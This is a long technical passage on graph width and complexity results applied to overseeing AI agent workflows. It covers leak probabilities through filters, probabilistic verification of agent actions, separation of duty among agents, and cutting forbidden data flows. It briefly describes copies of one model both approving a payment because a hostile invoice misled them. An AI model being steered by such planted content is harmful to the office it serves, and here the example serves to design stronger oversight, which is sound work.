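A small vertex cover number, as in the three-hub drawing, keeps the running time at most double exponential, however often the formula switches, according to a result by Lampis that Lokshtanov and colleagues cite. Using a standard solver for true-or-false problems can also reduce the running time in practice, but a naive translation of the check can destroy the structure that makes it easy. Bannach and Hecher show that, for the auditor check, such a translation can turn a graph of width 1 into a complete graph. Their own translation keeps the width bounded for every MSO formula. They expect it to be useful in practice for formulas that switch rarely, though they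 do not test this.

### The probability of a leak

If each link has a filter that usually blocks private data but sometimes fails, rather than always carrying or always blocking it, the overseer wants the probability that the data gets out. In the office, each filter is assumed to fail independently with probability 0.1. Data from the customer records reaches the send tool if the first filter fails and then either the filter on the direct link fails or both filters on the route through the reviewer fail. The probability is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.99) = 0.0109$, or about 1.1%.

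This is the two-terminal reliability problem. On a larger graph many routes share links, so one cannot just multiply along each route and combine the results. Trying every pattern of failures on the three-hub drawing would take $2^{2999}$ cases. Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, explain that the problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to verify. It remains #P-complete on graphs without directed cycles, and also when every filter fails with probability one half.

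Small width makes the exact calculation feasible. For links that work in both directions, each row of the table records which of the bag's vertices are already connected through failed filters, and the probability of that pattern. Four vertices can be grouped in only 15 ways, so a bag of four needs at most 15 rows. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Network Reliability in Small Treewidth* (2017) gives a linear-time method for graphs of constant width.

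The same is true of Bayesian networks, which are graphs of uncertain events where the probability of each event depends on its direct causes. An overseer might use one if a single fault, such as a bad update, could disable several filters at once. The graph whose treewidth matters also links any two direct causes of the same event. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), every known exact method takes time exponential in the treewidth. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) argues that this difficulty is unavoidable for families of graphs whose width keeps growing, because wide graphs contain large grids, and a large grid can encode NP-hard problems. The proof assumed that these grids grow fast enough with the width, which mathematicians have since proved.

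But overseers rarely need an exact probability. Feng and colleagues give the first efficient way to estimate two-terminal reliability on graphs of any width. Simulating the workflow directly is impractical for a leak with a probability of one in a trillion, because almost no run would show it. Their method first estimates the probability that data reaches the most accessible vertices, saves the state of those searches, and restarts from those states to reach less likely vertices. With links in both directions, it takes about $m + n^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the three-hub drawing and an error of 10%, that is about 100 million steps.

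Estimating the probability that a warning fails to reach the reviewer is harder than estimating the probability that it arrives. If warnings get through 99.9999% of the time, an estimate of that figure to within 1% is too coarse to measure the one-in-a-million failure rate. Feng and colleagues prove that estimating the failure probability to within a small relative error is as hard as a counting problem for which researchers believe no efficient approximation exists. For rare safeguard failures, a small width could therefore still determine whether the estimate is feasible.

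### When failures are not independent

These estimates assume that filters fail independently, but a redaction tool that misses a name in one file will probably miss it in the next. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) instead calculates the highest violation probability consistent with what the overseer knows. Its policies are Datalog rules like those in FORGE, except that the facts can be uncertain.

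In one example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the outgoing file is sensitive with probability 0.272. If redaction instead fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, the probability is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. An office that blocks any file with a risk of 30% or more would then wrongly allow this one if it assumed independence.

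Computing the exact worst-case probability requires solving a linear program with a variable for each combination of facts, so its size doubles with every added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller semidefinite program that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. Its result may be higher than the exact worst case but never lower. They tested it on sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, with randomly generated probabilities. An action counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability exceeded a limit, which they set at 20%, 50% and 80%.

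| Method | Risky actions blocked | Blocked actions that were risky | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 0.2 seconds |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97–98% | 1.0 seconds |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60–70% | 100% | not reported |
| Rounding each probability to yes or no | 70–94% | 97–100% | not reported |

The independence assumption only partly explains the simulation's poor result. The inputs were ranges of probabilities, and the simulation picked a random value from each. When it used the top of each range instead, it blocked 83% to 96% of the risky actions. Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. When all the input files tended to be sensitive together and the limit was 20%, only 61% of the actions that the simulation blocked were risky.

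These tests show that the smaller problem stays close to the exact worst case on short runs. They don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent, and they exclude cases with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact answer took too long to compute. On a set of more complex programs, the new method took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.3. The worst case also becomes uninformative on long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent.

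Treewidth, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not use, could make the exact worst case feasible to compute on longer runs. Each bag gets its own probability distribution, and the distributions of neighbouring bags must match on the facts they share. On a tree decomposition, such distributions always combine into one for the whole run. The file example needs bags of three, three and two facts, so the linear program has $8 + 8 + 4 = 20$ variables instead of 64. For a fixed width, the number of variables grows linearly with the length of the run. This works if the overseer knows only the probability of each fact. Known correlations between facts in distant bags would require larger bags or a different method.

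### Does a large width make checks hard?

These results all show that small width makes checks feasible. For width to predict difficulty, something like the converse would also have to hold. The best evidence for it concerns constraint satisfaction problems, in which each vertex needs a value and each link has a list of permitted pairs of values. For instance, each agent might need a configuration (a model version, a data region and a set of permissions) compatible with those of the agents it communicates with.

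With $D$ possible configurations per agent, the table for a bag has up to $D^{k+1}$ rows, where $k$ is the width. With 20 configurations and a width of 3, each table has up to 160,000 rows, which is manageable. At a width of 9, the limit is about $10^{13}$ rows, which would take nearly three hours per bag to process at a billion rows a second.

*Can You Beat Treewidth?* (Marx, 2010) proves that no other feature of the graph allows a much faster method, assuming the Exponential-Time Hypothesis. Under this assumption, for any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth, no algorithm solves every constraint problem on those graphs in time $f(G) \cdot N^{o(k/\log k)}$, where $N$ is the size of the problem and $f$ can be any function of the graph $G$. The table method takes time $N^{O(k)}$, so its exponent is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Marx conjectures that the lower bound holds even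 without this factor.

The proof represents a 3-SAT problem with $m$ clauses on a graph of large width $k$, so that each vertex has to represent only about $(m \log k)/k$ pieces of the problem. Each vertex's list of values then has about $2^{(m \log k)/k}$ entries, up to constants in the exponent. If an algorithm's running time were the list length raised to a power much smaller than $k/\log k$, it would solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(m)}$ time, which is faster than the hypothesis allows. A narrow graph would need more pieces at each vertex, which would make the lists too long for the argument to work.

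Courcelle's theorem has a similar limit. Lokshtanov and colleagues cite a result by Kreutzer and Tazari that, under standard assumptions and for many natural classes of graphs, no algorithm can check MSO₂ formulas in polynomial time once the treewidth grows faster than a certain power of the logarithm of the graph's size.

Marx's theorem is about classes of graphs, however, and an overseer usually has one workflow. As Marx points out, trying every combination of values on a single graph with $v$ vertices takes time $N^{O(v)}$, which is polynomial in $N$ because $v$ is fixed. The theorem also allows each link to have a different list of permitted pairs, and it allows as many values as the proof needs. Real policies are often far more regular. The logging check, for instance, has the same rule on every link and stays easy even on a complete graph.

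## Assigning agents to steps under separation of duty

Separation of duty requires different people to do certain pairs of steps, so that nobody can, for example, both request a purchase and approve it. Although every such rule has the same form, a small graph width helps less here than it does with the logging check, because each step also has its own list of who may do it.

The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether every step can be assigned to somebody on its list without breaking any rule. Research on it began in 1997, according to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017). It mostly concerns employees, whom the literature calls users. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2013) also allows for software agents acting under a person's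 control, so "user" here means an agent or a human.

### A purchase in four steps

Suppose an office has three rules for purchases. The requester may not approve, the approver may not pay, and whoever receives the goods may not pay.

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Request | buying agent, manager |
| Approve | manager, finance agent |
| Receive | stock agent, buying agent |
| Pay | finance agent |

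Only the finance agent can pay, so the manager has to approve, which means the buying agent has to make the request. Either the stock agent or the buying agent can receive the goods, so two of the eight possible assignments are valid.

If the manager makes the request instead, this breaks no rule at first, but once the finance agent has approved it and the goods have arrived, nobody is allowed to pay. An administrator must then either grant an extra permission, which violates the policy, or cancel the purchase. To avoid such dead ends, a system that assigns steps during a run has to solve the assignment problem again each time it assigns one, with the earlier choices fixed.

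The purchase also fails if the manager is away, because the finance agent would have to both approve and pay. A workflow is called resilient if it can still finish when some users are absent. Resilience to any single absence can be tested by removing each user in turn and repeating the check. With AI agents, the test should also remove all the agents that run on the same provider's models as a group, since an outage would stop them together.

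### Why the lists matter

The constraint graph has a vertex for each step and an edge between any two steps that must go to different users. For the purchase, it is the path request–approve–pay–receive, which has width 1. Research on this problem uses $k$ for the number of steps, so $t$ stands for the constraint graph's width.

If every user may do every step, a valid assignment is a colouring of this graph, with users as colours. Deciding whether one exists for three users is the three-compartment problem from earlier, so workflow satisfiability is NP-hard.

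This version is easy when the width is small. If we take an elimination order of width $t$ and assign the steps in reverse, each step has at most $t$ neighbours that already have a user, so $t+1$ users are always enough. For instance, two interchangeable agents could handle the purchase. The tables for a tree decomposition never have to cover more than $t+1$ users, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the width.

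With a separate list for each step, the problem becomes list colouring, and the tables may have to distinguish between hundreds of users. Fellows, Fomin and colleagues (2010), in *On the Complexity of Some Colorful Problems Parameterized by Treewidth*, prove that list colouring is W[1]-hard for width. They start from a problem already known to be W[1]-hard. Given a graph whose vertices are divided into $g$ groups, can one choose a vertex from each group so that all the chosen vertices are linked? They turn it into an assignment problem in which the vertices are the users:

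1. Each group gets a main step, which any member of the group may do.
2. Each pair of unlinked users from different groups gets a small step, which only those two may do. Its user must differ from the users who do the two groups' main steps.

If two unlinked users both get main steps, nobody is left to do their small step. A valid assignment therefore exists exactly when we can choose one user from every group so that all the chosen users are linked to each other. We get a decomposition of width $g$ by making a bag for each small step that contains that step and all the main steps. The new parameter (the width) is therefore no larger than the old one (the number of groups).

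Every edge in this construction touches one of the $g$ main steps, so its vertex cover number is small too. *List Colouring Trees in Logarithmic Space* (2022) points out that list colouring is therefore also W[1]-hard for vertex cover number. The check thus remains hard even when every rule involves one of a few central steps.

List colouring is still in XP. Fellows and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes time proportional to $n^{t+2}$ on a graph with $n$ vertices and width $t$. At a billion operations a second, a 200-step workflow would take about five minutes at width 3 and more than 100 billion years at width 10.

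Two related checks are W[1]-hard when parameterized by width, even when every user may do every step. The overseer makes the first during a run, when some steps already have users, to find out whether a fixed pool of users can finish the rest. The second adds a requirement to share the steps as evenly as possible, which Crampton, Gutin and Yeo call division of duty. The second check remains W[1]-hard when the parameter is the width plus the number of users.

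Width is more useful for deciding how many users to authorize. If every step has at least $t+1$ users on its list, assigning the steps in reverse elimination order always succeeds, whichever users are listed. With $t+2$ users per step, it still succeeds if any one user is absent. In the purchase, authorizing a second agent to pay would give every step two users, which is enough at width 1. Shorter lists are sometimes safe too, and Fellows and colleagues show how to find the smallest safe length in linear time when the width is fixed.

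### Patterns of shared work

A workflow usually has far fewer steps than an organization has users, so the number of steps $k$ is a natural parameter. Trying every assignment of $n$ users to the steps takes about $n^k$ attempts, and probably no algorithm can do much better for arbitrary rules.

Suppose $k$ steps must go to $k$ different agents, no two of which can exchange messages. Finding such agents is the independent set problem on the communication graph, so the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by $k$. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) describes this argument, which is due to Wang and Li.

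Many real rules are user-independent, which means that any assignment satisfying the rule still satisfies it after users swap identities. Examples include separation of duty, binding of duty (which requires the same user to do two steps), and rules that at least three people, or at most three, must share some set of steps. If all the rules are user-independent, the problem is FPT in $k$, even with arbitrary lists of authorized users.

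The method first decides which steps will share a user, without choosing the users. This grouping is called a pattern. All assignments with the same pattern satisfy the same user-independent rules, so the method needs to check each pattern only once. If a pattern passes, the method tries to assign each group a different user who is authorized for every step in the group. This is a matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

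The four purchase steps have 15 patterns, five of which satisfy the rules:

| Steps that share a user | Can the office staff it? |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| request and receive | yes, with the buying agent |
| request and pay | no |
| approve and receive | no |
| request and pay; approve and receive | no |

The number of patterns grows at most as fast as $2^{k \log_2 k}$, which equals $k^k$. The following table assumes 1,000 users.

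| Steps $k$ | Assignments | Patterns | $2^{k \log_2 k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10^{15}$ | 52 | 3,125 |
| 10 | $10^{30}$ | 115,975 | $10^{10}$ |
| 20 | $10^{60}$ | about $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ | about $10^{26}$ |

At a billion patterns a second, checking all the patterns for 20 steps would take about 14 hours.

This method is probably close to the best possible in the worst case. Gutin and Wahlström prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) that, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time $2^{ck \log_2 k}$ times a polynomial for any $c < 1$. Roughly, this hypothesis is that when the clauses of a satisfiability problem can be long, no method is much faster than trying all $2^n$ settings of its $n$ variables.

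The proof groups the $n$ variables into about $n/\log n$ steps, so choosing a user for a step sets about $\log n$ variables at once. The rules must refer to particular users without naming them, so the proof adds steps that only one user may do. A rule can then exclude one of these users by requiring a step to have a different user from the added step. Since $k \log k$ is about $n$, a faster way to assign the steps would give a faster way to solve satisfiability problems.

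If the only rules are separation and binding of duty, a different algorithm can assign agents to $k$ steps in time $2^k$ times a polynomial. For 20 steps, $2^k$ is only about a million. Karapetyan and Gutin doubt that the algorithm is fast in practice, because it takes nearly as long on easy cases as on hard ones.

### What solvers have managed

Real problems can be much easier than these bounds suggest. In *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints*, Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues (2016) describe a program that builds patterns one step at a time and abandons a partial pattern as soon as it breaks a rule or the available users cannot staff it. They tested it on three workflows from practice, for trip requests, IT financial reporting and quality budgeting, which had five, seven and nine steps. The program solved two versions of each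 in under a millisecond.

The larger tests used random problems with just enough rules that about half had a solution, because such problems tend to be the hardest. The program raised the practical limit from about 20 steps to about 50. With 18 steps, it could handle more than 100 million users in less than a second. At 40 steps, considering the steps in a good order reduced the search from 57 billion partial patterns to about a million.

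The program is this fast because there are few steps and it can discard most patterns early. A narrow constraint graph can't explain the speed. The 40-step problems include 80 rules that each cover five random steps. Linking every two steps that share one of these rules connects about 500 of the 780 possible pairs, so the width is at least 13 by the edge-counting bound.

An overseer may not need a special program. Karapetyan and Gutin tested three general-purpose solvers on similar problems, which they described in two ways. One description has a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a user with a step. The other adds a variable for each pair of steps that records whether the same user does both. The table shows the largest number of steps for which the median solving time was under a minute, with ten times as many users as steps.

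| Solver | User-and-step variables only | With variables for pairs of steps |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 19 | 50 |
| SAT4J | 16 | 47 |
| Z3 | 10 | 43 |

The added variables let a solver search for a pattern before assigning users. In these experiments, a better description of the problem mattered far more than the choice of solver.

Karapetyan and Gutin also handle rules that depend on agents' identities, by splitting each rule into cases. For example, a rule that the same department must do two steps has one case per department, and each case shortens the two steps' lists of permitted agents. If $\ell$ rules have at most $m$ cases each, the worst-case time grows by a factor of $m^\ell$. For ten rules with two cases each, that factor is 1,024. In the tests, problems with such rules took about as long as problems without them.

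### Approval by someone senior

A rule that the approver must be senior to the requester is not user-independent, because it can fail if the two swap identities. Crampton, Crowston and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints*, show that under the Exponential-Time Hypothesis, no algorithm for such rules is much faster in general than trying every assignment.

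However, the problem is FPT when the parameter is the number of steps plus the width of the users' hierarchy. The bags of the decomposition now contain users rather than steps. For each step assigned so far, the table records which user in the bag does it or, if that user is outside the bag, whether they are senior to, junior to or unrelated to each user in the bag. This is enough because a chain of command between two separate parts of the hierarchy must pass through the bag.

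Edges in the hierarchy should connect people only to their immediate superiors. A single chain of command then has width 1, whereas an edge for every senior–junior pair would make it a complete graph. At Royal Holloway, University of London, three deans each reported to all three vice principals. This part of the hierarchy has width 3, and the departments below the deans do not increase the width.

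For $n$ users, $k$ steps and a hierarchy of width $r$, the running time is proportional to

$$nk \cdot 4^k \cdot (r+2+3^{r+1})^k.$$

Ignoring constant factors, assigning four steps among 1,000 people in a tree-shaped hierarchy takes about 21 billion operations, or 21 seconds at a billion operations per second. Trying all $10^{12}$ assignments would take about 17 minutes. At width 3, the bound rises to about 16 hours, which is longer than trying every assignment. At that width, the method is faster than brute force only when there are more than about 3,800 people. Crampton, Crowston and colleagues expected later work to find faster algorithms.

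An office could apply the same rule to AI agents by requiring the approver to be above the requester in the delegation graph. If every agent gets its authority from only one other, this graph is a tree and the method runs fastest. A narrow communication graph similarly helps with the rule against choosing agents that can exchange messages. If every agent may do every step, the tables for the logging check also solve this assignment problem, because the unlogged agents form an independent set. For both rules, the relevant width is that of a graph of users, not the constraint graph.

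### When the users are copies of one model

Agent workflows often suit this theory. Even the largest workflow in Xavier and colleagues' benchmark, with 12 vertices, would have only about 4.2 million patterns. An office may process thousands of purchases, but each is a separate four-step problem unless a rule connects them, such as a limit on how often the same agent may approve the same supplier.

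Loops and branches fit the model less well. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo's definition does not allow repeated steps, so an overseer has to decide whether a second draft may go to a different reviewer from the first. The survey by dos Santos and Ranise describes methods that split a workflow with branches into several without them, but ten two-way choices in a row could produce 1,024 of these.

Separation of duty is trivial to satisfy if the office can start new agents at will. If a step has more authorized agents than "different user" rules, the office can assign it after all the other steps, because each rule excludes at most one agent and at least one will remain. With enough authorized agents for every step, this is true of every step and no search is needed.

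Separation of duty may not give the intended protection when the agents are all copies of one model. It works for people because a fraud needs two dishonest employees, and an honest mistake has to get past a second person. If one copy of a model requests a payment because of a hostile invoice, another copy may well approve it for the same reason. Suppose each copy accepts 1% of fraudulent invoices. If their errors were independent, both would accept one in 10,000. If they make the same errors, both accept one in 100, and the second agent adds no protection. Separate identities alone do not make the copies' errors less similar, though separate instructions or evidence might.

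A better rule would require the approver to be human or to run on a different model from the requester. This rule is class-independent, meaning that only the classes the users belong to matter. It is not user-independent, because it depends on which model each agent runs on. The survey reports that workflow satisfiability with such rules is still FPT in the number of steps.

Requiring different models also makes the width of the constraint graph useful again. List colouring is hard when parameterised by width because the lists can include any number of users. If the office has five models and enough agents on each, it only needs to choose a model for each step. A constraint graph of width 3 then needs at most $5^4 = 625$ rows per bag, even if the workflow has hundreds of steps. The check would still treat any two models as independent, although models with similar training data might make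 many of the same mistakes.

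## Blocking forbidden data flows at least cost

When a check finds that private data can reach an outside tool, someone has to decide which permissions to revoke. A reachability search can find the problem in linear time, but it doesn't show which of the many possible repairs would do the least damage.

The overseer lists forbidden pairs, each consisting of a data source and a purpose that its data must not reach. Every link has a cost, which is what the office would lose without it. The design problem, known as multicut, is to break every path between every forbidden pair by removing the set of links with the lowest total cost. The aim is to satisfy a policy, not to lower the workflow's width.

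### One forbidden pair or several

With a single forbidden pair, this is the minimum cut problem, which has fast algorithms. They treat each link's cost as the capacity of a pipe and find the largest possible flow from the source to the purpose. The links that limit this flow are the set with the lowest total cost to remove. For example, the office could keep customer records away from the send tool by removing either the link from the records to the writing agent or both links into the send tool. If the first option costs 10 and the second costs 4 + 3 = 7, the second is better. The writing agent could still use the records, but a person would have to send the replies.

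One minimum cut is also enough when no listed source may reach any listed purpose. We add one vertex that feeds all the sources and another that all the purposes feed into, and give the new links weights too high for the minimum cut to include them. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls agents' tool calls, uses this construction. It may remove only links that belong to the current call, so it must choose between blocking the call and removing the links that feed forbidden data into its arguments.

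The problem becomes harder when different sources have different forbidden purposes. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Parameterized Vertex Multicut*, summarise what is known:

| Number of forbidden pairs | Links that work both ways | One-way links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Good approximations are also hard to guarantee. With two-way links, a known method can block $p$ pairs at a cost within a factor of order $\log p$ of the lowest possible. The guarantees are much worse for one-way links, even on graphs without directed cycles.

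### Consent in a data workflow

Forbidden pairs arise when people refuse consent for some uses of their data. A customer might let a shop use their address for product recommendations but not for advertising. *Consent Management in Data Workflows* (Filipczuk, Gerding and Konstantinidis, 2023) studies how a company can respect such choices with the smallest loss.

The workflow is a directed graph with three kinds of vertices: the user's data, the algorithms that process it, and the purposes it serves. Each purpose's value depends on the part of the workflow that still reaches it. The company wants the subgraph with the highest total value in which no forbidden pair is connected. If the values can be arbitrary functions, the problem is NP-hard even with only two forbidden pairs, because it includes multicut as a special case.

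The experiments use a simple additive rule to assign value. Each piece of user data starts with a value, each algorithm's output is worth the sum of its inputs, and a purpose is worth the sum of what reaches it. The rule ignores that inputs can overlap, as when two data sets reveal the same thing, and that some data sets are more useful together.

Suppose a purchase history worth 3 and an address worth 2 both feed a profile service, which serves advertising and recommendations. Each purpose receives 5, so the workflow is worth 10. Filipczuk and colleagues compare five ways to remove links:

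- **Random link:** remove a random link from each forbidden path. This serves as a baseline.
- **First link:** remove the first link of each forbidden path, so the data never enters the system.
- **Pair by pair:** find a minimum cut for one forbidden pair, remove it, update the values and go on to the next pair.
- **All pairs at once:** give each link a fixed cost, equal to its value times the number of purposes it leads to, and have a solver find the cheapest multicut.
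- **Exhaustive search:** try every way of choosing one link from each forbidden path, and keep the best result.

The first two methods are described as polynomial, but both start by listing every path, and a chain of 30 diamond-shaped subgraphs has about a billion paths. Finding and breaking one path at a time would avoid listing them all.

Only the exhaustive search always finds the best answer. The profile service is enough to make three of the others fail:

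| Forbidden flows | Method | Links removed | Value left | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| history to advertising | first link | history–profile | 4 | 5 |
| history to both purposes | pair by pair | profile–advertising, then history–profile | 2 | 4 |
| history to both purposes, address to advertising | all pairs at once | both links into the profile service, or both links out of it | 0 | 2 |

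In the second case, the method starts with advertising and removes the link to it, at a cost of 5, because removing the history link would cost 6. It then has to remove the history link anyway to protect recommendations, and removing that link alone would have blocked both flows.

The third failure comes from double counting. The best plan removes the history link and the advertising link, which have fixed costs of 6 and 5. Both costs include the history's contribution to advertising, worth 3, so the true loss is 8, but the solver adds them to get 11. It therefore selects a plan that costs 10 and destroys the whole workflow.

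Real workflows and privacy choices were hard to obtain, so the researchers tested the methods on random graphs with five stages. The table shows average results for 50 forbidden pairs. The dense graphs had at least 20% of the possible links between successive stages.

| | 100 vertices, sparse | 1,000 vertices, sparse | 100 vertices, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, pair by pair | 0.22 s | 2.6 s | 0.45 s |
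| Time, all pairs at once | 6.5 s | 74 s | 11 s |
| Value left, all pairs at once | 18% | 89% | 33% |

The small sparse graphs lose so much value because they have only 50 data vertices and five purposes. Fifty forbidden pairs are a fifth of the 250 possible pairs, compared with 0.2% in the large graphs. The choice of method matters most on dense graphs. On one dense graph with 822 forbidden paths, solving for all pairs at once kept 32% of the value, going pair by pair kept 25%, and removing first links kept 16%.

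With ten forbidden pairs, the exhaustive search took over four hours on the small sparse graphs. It kept 79.39% of the value on average, while solving for all pairs at once kept 79.30%. The search took this long partly because it is crude. These graphs have about one forbidden path per pair, with four links each, so the search tries about $4^{10}$ combinations, or a million.

The tiny gap in value is encouraging, but it comes from sparse graphs with few forbidden pairs, where double counting rarely matters. On the dense graphs, the exhaustive search usually failed to finish within 60 hours even for one pair, so the loss relative to the optimum is unknown there. A revised version, *Graph Theory for Consent Management* (2024), suggests treating users with the same preferences as one user, so that a company with millions of customers would need to solve the problem only once for each set of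 preferences.

### One hub can be enough to make it hard

Suppose many helpers communicate only through one hub, and some pairs of helpers must not share data. The workflow graph is a star, so its width is 1. If the overseer can remove only whole links, it can separate two helpers only by removing at least one of their links to the hub. To remove the fewest links, the overseer must find the smallest set of helpers that includes at least one from every forbidden pair.

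This is the vertex cover problem on the graph of forbidden pairs. The logging check was also vertex cover, but on the workflow graph, and it is trivial when that graph is a star. Here the policy can forbid any set of pairs, so the graph can have any shape and the problem is NP-hard. Garg, Vazirani and Yannakakis, in *Primal-Dual Approximation Algorithms for Integral Flow and Multicut in Trees*, prove the equivalence with vertex cover and give an efficient algorithm for all trees that finds a solution with at most twice the minimum cost. Atalig, Chrobak and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Connected Multicuts of Weighted Trees*, note that a better guarantee is impossible under standard assumptions.

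The problem becomes easy on a star if the overseer can revoke read and write permissions separately. To stop data from flowing from one helper to another, the overseer can revoke either the first helper's permission to write to the hub or the second's permission to read from it. Consider a new graph with the write permissions on the left, the read permissions on the right, and an edge for each forbidden flow. Every edge joins a write permission to a read permission, so the graph is bipartite, and vertex cover can be solved in polynomial time on bipartite graphs.

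*Directed paths on a tree* (Durand de Gevigney, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) cites a more general result for trees whose links each carry data in one direction. On every such tree, multicut is a linear program with an optimal solution in whole numbers. The hub becomes such a tree if we split each helper into a writer and a reader.

For example, suppose five helpers, A to E, are arranged in a ring, and neighbours must not share data in either direction. If only whole links can be removed, the overseer must remove three. Each helper belongs to two of the five forbidden pairs, so removing two helpers' links would block at most four pairs. Removing the links of A, B and D blocks all five.

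With separate permissions, there are ten forbidden flows, and each permission is involved in two of them, so at least five permissions must be revoked to block them all. Revoking all five read permissions or all five write permissions is enough, but no other set of five is.

The plan that removes five permissions removes one fewer than the plan that cuts three whole links, but it stops all communication between helpers, including the ten flows that the policy allows. Cutting the three links still lets C and E share data in both directions, which preserves two allowed flows, the most that any plan can. An overseer who values those flows should therefore not choose a plan only by how many permissions it removes.

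The two least-cost plans affect the office differently. Removing read permissions leaves the helpers able to report results to the hub but not receive its instructions, while removing write permissions leaves them able to receive instructions but not report results. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports similar choices for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, and 3% of tasks on Google's services. In these cases, more than one minimal set of permissions is sufficient. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

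The additive consent problem remains hard even with separate permissions. With one hub, the value left is the total value of the sources that keep their links, multiplied by the number of purposes that keep theirs. If every source is worth 1, the company must choose sources and purposes with no forbidden pair between them, maximizing the number of sources times the number of purposes. This is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is NP-hard. The additive problem, whose complexity Filipczuk and colleagues left open, is therefore NP-hard even when the workflow has width 1.

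### Measuring the workflow and the policy as one graph

The width of a star does not reflect the complexity of the policy. To account for the policy, we can add an edge to the workflow graph for each forbidden pair and measure the width of the combined graph. For a star, the combined width is always one more than the width of the graph of forbidden pairs. The ring of five helpers has width 2, so the combined graph has width 3. In the office, forbidding flows from the inbox and the customer records to the send tool adds two edges but leaves the width at 2.

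Gottlob and Lee (2007), in *A logical approach to multicut problems*, showed that multicut is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is this combined width. They described the problem in monadic second-order logic, so that Courcelle's theorem, in its version for optimisation, applies. If $F$ is the set of removed links and $P(s,t)$ means that $s$ and $t$ are a forbidden pair, a suitable formula is

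$$\forall s\,\forall t\,\bigl[P(s,t) \rightarrow \exists X\,(s \in X \wedge t \notin X \wedge \text{every link that leaves } X \text{ is in } F)\bigr].$$

For each forbidden pair, $X$ is a region that contains the source but not the purpose, and the overseer has removed every link out of it. The formula refers to the forbidden pairs as well as the links, so the tree decomposition must cover both, and the width of the workflow alone is not enough.

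A general method based on this formula would take time at least double exponential in the width. *Multicut Algorithms via Tree Decompositions* (Pichler, Rümmele and Woltran, 2010) gives a faster method for two-way links. Each row of a bag's table sorts the bag's vertices into groups, with no forbidden pair in the same group. The method removes all links between groups, and the row records the fewest links removed so far. Every forbidden pair appears together in some bag, where the method can check it.

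For the ring of helpers, we can keep the hub and A in every bag and work through the other helpers in order around the ring. After we forget B, the table covers the hub, A and C. After we add D and forget C, it covers the hub, A and D.

| Groups | Fewest links removed, with C as the third vertex | Fewest links removed, with D as the third vertex |
|---|---|---|
| all three together | 1 | 2 |
| hub and A; third vertex alone | 2 | 2 |
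| hub and third vertex; A alone | 2 | 2 |
| A and third vertex; hub alone | 2 | 3 |
| all separate | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, for example, A and C both stay connected to the hub, so only B has lost its link. Adding E then brings the lowest total in every row to 3, which matches the earlier answer. The same method would work for a ring of 1,000 helpers, and no bag would need more than 15 rows.

The running time is at most proportional to $w^{2w}$ times the size of the input, where $w$ is the combined width. In practice, a more useful guide is the number of rows in a bag, which is at most 203 at width 5 and 678,570 at width 10. Pichler and colleagues also give a slower version that lists all the optimal cuts without repeats, which would let an overseer show the alternatives to whoever approves the change.

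The formula also works for one-way links if we count only the arrows that leave $X$. Each row then records which of the bag's vertices may reach which others, instead of sorting them into groups. Four vertices have 355 possible records, compared with 15 groupings, so the check takes more computation but is still feasible at small widths. These tables assume a fixed cost per link, so they do not solve the additive consent problem.

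The combined width would also be small if Anthropic's 999 helpers worked in pairs, one writing a proof and the other checking it, and the two had to be kept apart. In the three-hub drawing, this would raise the width only from 3 to 4. But the answer would be to disconnect one helper in each pair from all three hubs, which would remove 1,497 links and leave half the helpers unable to work. Access rules for individual entries in the stores would be better, but the overseer would first have to draw those entries as separate vertices.

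### When the combined width is large

A policy that forbids many pairs can make the combined graph very wide without making the problem hard. If two departments of 400 helpers each share one hub, and no helper may share data with the other department, the combined width is 401, but the overseer only has to disconnect one department from the hub.

Atalig and colleagues give a method for such cases when the workflow is a tree with two-way links. It groups the vertices in forbidden pairs into types, so that vertices of the same type have the same forbidden partners. With $d$ types, the running time grows as $4^d$ times the number of these vertices, which is about a million steps for 1,000 helpers of five types.

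A policy may also forbid all but a few data flows. *Complexity of the multicut problem, in its vanilla, partial and generalized versions* (Bentz and Le Bodic, 2020) proves that multicut takes polynomial time if the workflow has small width after we add an edge for each *permitted* pair instead of each forbidden pair. Only permitted pairs whose vertices both appear in some forbidden pair count. An overseer can therefore measure the width of both combined graphs and use the narrower one.

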